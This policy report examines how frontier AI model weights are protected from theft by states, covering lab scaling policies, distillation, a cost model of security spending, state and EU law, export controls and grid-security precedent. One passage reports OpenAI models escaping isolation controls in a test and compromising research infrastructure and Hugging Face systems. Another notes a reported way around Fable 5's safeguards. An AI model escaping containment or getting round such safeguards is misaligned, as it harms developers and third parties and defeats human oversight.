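Weights are useless without computing power. A state with few advanced chips could not run a stolen model for millions of users or keep thousands of copies working on research, which limits the economic and military value of a theft. Controls on chip exports and security for weights therefore support each other.

Computing power is a much weaker barrier to a narrow and damaging use. Anthropic estimates that each of its two main cryptographic results cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges customers. At that rate, a state could pay for 100 such projects with $10 million, the budget of one routine operation on RAND's scale. Its costs would differ because it would use its own chips and electricity, but money would hardly stop it. Finding people to check the results might be harder. Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers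 then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. An intelligence service that already employs cryptographers could do that checking faster than most thieves.

### Distillation as a substitute

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. The rival needs only customer accounts, though the developer may try to detect and close them. In September 2026 US security agencies said that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

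It is less clear how good a copy distillation produces. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several tests while using far less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to new methods, including distillation. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof that R1 drew on OpenAI's o1, and points out that R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, but that excluded earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A firm that distills a model therefore still needs a large training operation, whereas a thief with the weights can start using the model immediately.

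Distillation can also copy only the abilities that a developer lets customers use. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model in September 2026, it said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. An ordinary customer could not easily distill those abilities, and nobody outside a laboratory can distill a model that has no outside users, but someone with the weights would have all of the model's abilities. Distillation therefore weakens the case for guarding a widely available model much more than the case for guarding an unreleased one.

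### Research secrets

A rival could also steal research ideas instead of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such know-how, and the experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a valuable idea. This method uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. A rival that had learned it before its publication could have used it in every later model.

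Brundage accepts that protecting most such secrets would cost too much, because a researcher can remember one and pass it on in "a sentence or two". Brundage considers weights more practical to protect and compares them to the private keys that secure websites rely on. Few people need to handle those keys directly, even though billions use the systems that depend on them. Some of the keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it.

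Brundage also argues that research secrets matter only because they lead to better weights or better use of them, and that both require chips, which governments can control to some extent. This reply is strongest when the rival country is short of chips. A country with plenty of chips and good engineers could use stolen ideas to train its own weights, and securing the American weights would not prevent that. A rule about weights would delay such a rival less, and protecting at least the most important research ideas would matter more.

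A thief who takes a model's weights may also learn some of how the model was made. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and they treat securing the underlying model as a precondition for protecting know-how.

### Which models justify the cost

Protecting a model's weights helps most when the model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can, and it helps less as open-weight models catch up. Brundage similarly wants very strong security for a few systems and sees real benefits in leaving others open. A rule could therefore cover models only while they are well ahead of open-weight ones, which would spare companies the expense of guarding old weights forever. Someone would have to keep measuring the gap, and estimates of it already differ by several months.

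Such a rule would also have to apply before release. The models that exposed the cryptographic weaknesses had no public users at the time, so a rule that applied only from release would not yet have covered them.

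## What laboratories do without being compelled

Until a model has public users, its developer decides almost alone how well to guard the weights. Several developers have published policies for making that decision, and most promise stronger protection if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Some laws now require such a policy, but Anthropic and OpenAI first wrote theirs voluntarily and still use them for commitments that go beyond the law.

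### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its strongest models now have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to judge ASL-3 security against "non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights", which left out foreign intelligence services.

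Anthropic narrowed that promise on May 14, 2025, the same month it first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, it had excluded only state-compromised insiders who were "highly sophisticated." Anthropic's version log (Anthropic, 2026) describes the change as a minor revision that excludes any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised. But RAND's experts thought bribery was likely to work even for criminals, so the exclusion covers one of the likelier ways to lose the weights.

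Anthropic repeated both exclusions in its August 2026 risk report and added that no frontier developer can yet stop the excluded attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is, lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access, and a ban on unapproved software. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted the caveats and did not say which six. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive, relative to other ways of getting the model, as it verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder.

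Anthropic rewrote its entire scaling policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of the policy's four thresholds set expectations for protection against theft.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
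|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses of the model | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

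Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column on its own. Even that column may be too weak in the last row, where Anthropic wants protection against groups backed by "top-tier states", because SL4 is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. The SL5 Task Force designed its stricter draft for a laboratory in much the same position. Anthropic still leaves room for a stricter requirement, because it would base it on the strongest plausible attacker.

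ai.rud.is points out that hacking ability has no threshold of its own in this policy, though it drove more of the changes in the August report than any other subject. A model that can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography could therefore be a prime target for a spy service without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Anthropic has kept a conditional version of its old promise to pause. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These conditions may rarely be met. In early 2025 Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition.

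Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The company's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. An annual outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the security works.

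A failure at Anthropic suggests why outside checks matter, although it involved safeguards against misuse rather than the security of model weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It disclosed the failure itself, but only after the filters had been off for eleven months.

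### What OpenAI promises

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them must have adequate security before OpenAI deploys it. At the "Critical" level, protection must start during development. The "Critical" requirement is better for preventing theft, since a spy service could steal a model long before its release.

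The framework is less clear about whom the security has to stop. It lists familiar practices, such as layered defenses, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and regular outside audits, but describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy new laws, adds encryption of unreleased weights, approval by several people for access, and limits on how fast anyone can query a model's parameters. Neither document names a state attacker or a RAND level. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, two common forms of assurance that cover information security in general but don't show that a company could withstand an intelligence service.

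AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary on the 2025 version, calls for OpenAI to specify which attackers it plans to withstand, as Anthropic had, and to provide the results of outside tests. It also notes that OpenAI had previously declined to share security incidents. Anthropic's stated exclusions are more useful than OpenAI's silence about which attackers it plans to withstand, because customers and legislators can at least see where the protection stops.

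OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. It appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations, but can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The first real test came on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI began strengthening encryption and other protection for the weights. These protections came late, since the model already existed and staff were using it, but the company did pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

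OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI restarted its largest delayed training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical.

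In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It seems to have missed that target. It released Astra on September 3 under the existing framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November OpenAI announced that an outside security firm, Cathedral, would help test its defenses.

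The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far standards could slip, but OpenAI's security would still depend partly on how careful its competitors are.

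### Other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, finds that several AI companies' policies share features such as conditions for halting development and some form of oversight, but that each reflects a distinct approach. The record of Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore a poor guide to what Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers would do under pressure. Google DeepMind says it has reached SL2 but has not published evidence. Companies that publish their weights, as Z.ai does, need to keep them secret only until release, so a promise to prevent theft means less for them.

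### Why a company may protect too little

When a state steals a model, the developer may lose sales or some of its lead, but it does not bear the harm to people whose messages the thief decrypts. That harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it, as pollution does. A company that weighs only its own losses will tend to buy too little security, even if it is well run and honest.

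Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a theft may never become public. Brundage notes that a company might therefore lose neither money nor reputation, even though the theft harms its users and national security. Executives also have to weigh a possible loss in several years against a delay this month.

The main drawback of security measures is that they slow research. Restricting access to the weights means fewer people can work on a model, and separating teams means fewer people work on each problem. Brundage thinks most individual measures have modest effects, but that a company could not accept one that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. Companies therefore add security gradually, doing as much as they think they can manage. He expected this would not be enough to keep sophisticated state attackers away from the very powerful models he anticipated.

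Each laboratory also has a reason to wait for others to develop security tools. If one pays to develop chips that keep weights encrypted, or software that lets staff use a model without copying it, other laboratories can benefit too, so the one that pays captures only part of the value.

### A worked example

The Gordon-Loeb model, named after Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, shows how a company's best choice can differ from society's. Suppose a company that spends nothing extra on security has a probability v of suffering a breach. Spending an amount z reduces the probability to v/(1 + z/a). The constant a measures how hard the risk is to reduce: spending a cuts it in half, and spending three times a cuts it to a quarter. If a breach would cost the company L, its expected loss plus its spending comes to:

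vL/(1 + z/a) + z

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount to spend, z = √(avL) − a.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that v is 0.5, a is $50 million, and a theft would cost the company $2 billion and society $20 billion, including the company's share.

| | If the company counts only its own loss | If it counts society's loss |
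|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Best spending on security | $174 million | $657 million |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 11% | 3.5% |
| Society's expected loss | $2.24 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Society's expected loss plus spending | $2.41 billion | $1.36 billion |

Going from the left column to the right costs $483 million and saves society about $1.5 billion in expected losses. Only about $153 million of that saving goes to the company, so a manager who answers to shareholders would reject the spending. The gap between the company's saving and society's depends entirely on the harm to outsiders. If a free model with the same abilities were about to appear, society might lose little more than the company would, and the company would already be spending about the right amount.

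The model's biggest omission is that attackers adapt. It holds v and a fixed, but a spy service that meets a stronger defense can assign more people, try again, or switch from hacking to bribery. If adapting doubled a to $100 million, spending $657 million would leave a 6.6 percent chance of a breach instead of 3.5 percent. Society's best response would then be to spend $900 million, which would still leave a 5 percent chance.

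If *a* rose above $1 billion, a company counting only its own $2 billion loss would do best to spend nothing on this threat, because each dollar would buy too little protection. That resembles a company declaring the strongest attackers out of scope. For society, with $20 billion at stake, spending would still be worthwhile until *a* reached $10 billion.

A thief who finds one laboratory too difficult may also adapt by targeting a less careful one with a similar model, so part of the risk the first laboratory avoids shifts to the second. The formula also assumes that security improves smoothly with money, but protection comes partly in large steps, such as a shielded building or a new chip, and takes time as well as money. No company knows its own v, a or L with any precision.

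### The case for trusting the laboratories

Laboratories have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights. A public theft could give competitors a company's main product and drive away customers. The engineers who built the systems also know them better than any regulator could.

The laboratories' conduct in 2026 gives this argument some support. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay on its most important model. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic held back Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release until it had better safeguards. Both decisions put the companies at some disadvantage against close competitors.

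But these were mostly precautions against misuse, or against models acting on their own. OpenAI's pause followed an incident in which its models escaped their isolation controls during an internal test. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI, recounts that the models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that OpenAI's experts had overestimated the controls. An accident like that has an identifiable developer and a victim who can complain. A quiet theft by a foreign state may have neither, so the pressure that worked in August would be weaker.

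Expertise does not settle how much to spend, either. A laboratory's engineers may know the best way to limit outgoing data and still work for a company that thinks the resulting delays are too expensive. Their knowledge is a good reason to let each laboratory choose its methods, but a weaker reason to let it choose which attackers to defend against.

The companies' own documents suggest that competition is weakening their voluntary commitments. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment because it feared that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That may well be a sound reason for one company to continue, but it also means that no single company can be relied on to keep such a commitment. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its industry recommendations would be through third parties that oversee all the relevant developers, and in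 a June policy proposal Anthropic (2026) added that "transparency alone is not sufficient". OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, so these requests are not purely selfless. Still, a rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

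## What the law already requires

No American law sets a level of security that frontier developers in general must meet for their model weights. Three states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but only California's is in force so far. The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation and contracts, except for 18 days in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. The European Union requires "adequate" protection, a binding but vague standard.

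### Three states, one template

California came first with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its definitions and structure, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

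The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects. One is how the developer keeps anyone, inside or outside the company, from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission. That wording is broad enough to include a foreign intelligence service, but the law doesn't mention one. It also doesn't specify which practices a company must adopt or how strong they must be.

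California's law requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as disclose it. If a company promises in its framework that two people will approve all access to the weights, then quietly drops the practice, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. But a company that has declared state attackers out of scope, as Anthropic has, does not break its framework if those attackers gain access. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the law makes voluntary promises enforceable, it gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

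Outsiders may not learn much from the published frameworks either. Developers can redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, though they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defenses would help an attacker.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no minimum standard, and proposes that a federal agency write and enforce standards. The lack of a minimum is the law's main weakness as a template for securing weights, because a developer with SL2 security and one with SL4 security could both comply fully.

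Two details of the wording could narrow the protection further. First, the law does not define "unreleased". The word probably refers to weights the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers use only through the developer's servers. But a company could argue that it covers only models not yet launched, in which case the duty would end at launch even though the weights were still secret and worth stealing.

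The second is the definition of "catastrophic risk", the danger that the frameworks exist to manage. It covers harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Risks from how a developer stores a model are included, but only if the incident involves the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Spies who used a stolen model to break encryption would normally be directing it themselves, so the use of stolen weights that currently looks most attractive to a state may fall outside the definition.

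### Thefts that developers need not report

Under all three state laws, a theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model would usually not have to report the theft at that point, because any harm would come later and might never be traceable to it. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

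New York once considered a broader test. An early 2025 version of its bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Stealing a model that could help build weapons would probably have met that test immediately. Legislators later replaced that text with language modeled on California's.

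Whistleblowers might fill part of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law, which includes breaking its own framework. That would cover an engineer who knew the company had stopped following its published rules for the weights and reported it. But an engineer who thought the rules themselves were too weak would have to show a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk to be protected.

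### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

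New York's larger innovation is a dedicated regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law at large developers' expense. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests it may seek a similar leading role in AI. The office can write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. It could plausibly require companies to say more about how they guard their weights, but its power to require SL3 is much more doubtful, because the act does not clearly authorize it to set security standards.

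In November 2025, while RAISE awaited the governor's decision, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for requiring "reasonable" cybersecurity protections. The amended act has no separate duty of that kind. Although "reasonable" is a loose standard, a court could have judged whether a company's defenses met it. Under the amended act, the main question is whether the company described its defenses and followed its description.

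Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026, phases in its requirements more slowly. Once it takes effect in January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents, publish a transparency report with each new model and respect whistleblower protections. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves, their owners and a contact. The duties that bear most on weights, to publish a framework and follow it, begin only in January 2028. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

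An annual audit also begins in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify Illinois as the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and can read the unredacted framework, including security practices withheld from the public, though the company can insist that this happens on its premises. But the auditor will check whether the company complied with the act, which sets no level of security. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, similarly criticizes an audit that OpenAI has proposed for federal law because it would test a laboratory against its own framework.

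### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. An American company must comply if it offers such a model in the EU.

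The EU's Code of Practice for these models, completed in July 2025, explains what "adequate" might involve. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". A company that expects foreign intelligence services to attack should therefore include them, but the Code doesn't explicitly require every company to defend against states. The chapter also lists measures such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device and location that holds them, though companies may substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

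The Code exempts a model from its rules on securing weights if a more capable model's weights are free to download. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to ten months, so a new model could become exempt within a year of its release, although its developer might still choose to guard the weights. The Code also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

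Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that violate the article up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Duty concerning weights | Required security level | State attackers | Maximum fine | Start |
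|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish practices and follow them | None | Not mentioned | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish practices in detail and follow them | None | Not mentioned | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Publish practices, follow them and hire an auditor | None | Not mentioned | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2028 for these duties |
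| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Protect the model and its infrastructure | "Adequate" | Covered by the Code if the developer expects them | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Enforceable since August 2026 |

### Federal orders and contracts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for testing how well frontier models can hack, and to define which models count as "covered". It also sets up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws and provides for early access by trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order explicitly bars its use to create mandatory licensing. It may help the government learn which models are most worth stealing, but it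 gives no agency the power to require companies to secure them better.

Defense contracts can impose firmer conditions. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks that include insiders, tampering and theft. These requirements bind a developer only through a contract, and a frontier developer may not have one. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and barred defense contractors from using them on government work. Security rules that depended on defense contracts could miss such a company, even if its models were dangerous.

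### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

The department relied on export law, which controls information as well as goods. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without public comment, by sending an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, another legal publication, the department had used such letters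 fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to keep users away from the hacking abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's side of the technical dispute.

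Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Kahn also reports that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

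The order also covered Anthropic's own employees who were foreign nationals. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, points out that the company has many. The rule treated a researcher who needed a model for work the same as a customer abroad, and a citizen of a close ally the same as a citizen of China. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that it would drive Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories back to China. He made this prediction right after the order, but the concern is reasonable, since Thiergart thinks laboratories cannot replace the foreign citizens on their technical staff. Any who left would also take their know-how with them.

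The department eased the license requirement in two stages. On June 26 it exempted a list of trusted organizations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies by Mills's count. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. But the letter applied only to Mythos 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a license for Fable 5, the model with more safeguards.

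On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the change to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned to customers on July 1.

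The order's legal basis was weak in several respects. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department cited its powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require licenses where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner in the world. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised that remote use of software is not an export, because the customer never receives the software. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that authority now. An Anthropic customer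 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Mills describes the June letter as the first use of export controls on model weights, but the letter was broader and named the models themselves, as a Harvard Law Review blog essay on the case notes. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 specifically covered weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

Even an enforced export rule for weights would do little against theft. It could stop a developer from sending weights to a data center or partner abroad without a license, which would limit where copies exist. But it would not require the developer to secure its copies at home, and foreign spies would ignore the licensing requirement. The June controls addressed theft even less, because they restricted who could use the models and did not regulate how Anthropic stored them.

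The episode shows that the government can act within hours when it thinks a model is dangerous. But it had no standard for Anthropic to meet, so the company could not have known in advance how to comply, and the terms for lifting the controls were negotiated. In its statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules. The voluntary system was also changing in practice. On June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of trusted partners.

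### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government standing authority over frontier models, but they mainly cover testing and release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. According to Mills, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These tests could identify the models that most need protection. But if "full access" meant handing over the weights, the NSA would hold another copy that a foreign state could try to steal.

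Three other proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how much they would ask of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
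- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A power to block releases comes too late to prevent a theft before release, even if the regulator makes good security a condition of approval. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed because they would work inside the company and could inspect how it stores its weights, if their mandate extended that far. The Act's form of liability seems better suited to a model that escapes or misbehaves than to one that a spy service steals and directs. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would not begin until the second half of 2028.

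None of these three proposals would override stronger state laws, but a separate Senate draft would replace state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the bill, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The senators had published no text when the article appeared in September. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks could require better security for weights if the final definition covered harm caused by someone who stole them.

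OpenAI also wants Congress to copy the state laws' main requirements into federal law and then replace the state laws. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that Congress can cancel state laws immediately, but a federal regulator would need years to develop its tests and recruit qualified assessors. The Trump administration could weaken the state laws sooner, since a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge those it considers too burdensome. If the state laws fell before a federal replacement was working, American developers could again abandon their published promises about weights without a penalty under these laws.

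## Mandatory security standards in the power grid

American power companies have had to meet binding cybersecurity standards since 2008, so their record is some of the best evidence of what similar rules could do for model weights. The comparison is limited because the standards exist to keep the electricity on, whereas an AI laboratory has to keep a file secret, and because the grid has far more companies and sites than frontier AI does.

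### From voluntary rules to binding ones

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began as a voluntary body after a 1965 blackout in the Northeast (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025, *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*). Its rules stayed voluntary for four decades. In August 2003, another blackout, lasting two days, hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *The Effect of North American Electric Reliability Corporation Critical Infrastructure Protection Standards* (Ladendorff, 2014) puts the economic losses at more than $6 billion.

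Two years later, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress provided for a single organization to write and enforce binding standards, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC chose NERC in July 2006. NERC's *Five-Year Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessment Report* (2024) explains that the organization is not a government agency, though FERC approves its budget every year. Six regional bodies help NERC enforce the standards.

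NERC's general reliability rules became binding in 2007. Its security rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, followed in 2008, and companies had until July 2010 to comply in full. The 14 current standards cover areas such as staff training, network perimeters, software patches and suppliers. The deadline for full compliance came almost seven years after the 2003 blackout, even though the disaster had prompted action and an industry body was already in place.

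### Who writes the standards

The industry drafts the standards and the government approves them. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, set a deadline, and demand changes to a standard it has just approved.

*Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, shows the steps in developing one recent standard, CIP-015-2. NERC opened the project in June 2025 in response to a FERC order and took comments on its scope that summer. It published a draft in December and held the final ballot in February and March 2026. Companies registered with NERC cast 251 votes, and the standard passed with 87 percent approval. NERC's board adopted it in June and sent it to FERC on July 1. FERC approved it on August 10, according to *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) by Dragos, which sells security tools to utilities.

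The companies that must obey a standard vote on it first. Voting brings in people who know what a new rule might break. One drafter gave Sahin and colleagues the example of the small generators that restart the grid after a blackout. If compliance costs drove them out of business, a security rule would make the grid less reliable. But the voters also have an interest in rules that cost them little to follow, and FERC's power to give orders is the main check on that interest. There are only a handful of frontier AI laboratories, so under a similar system each would have much more say over its own rules than a power company does.

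### High, medium and low impact

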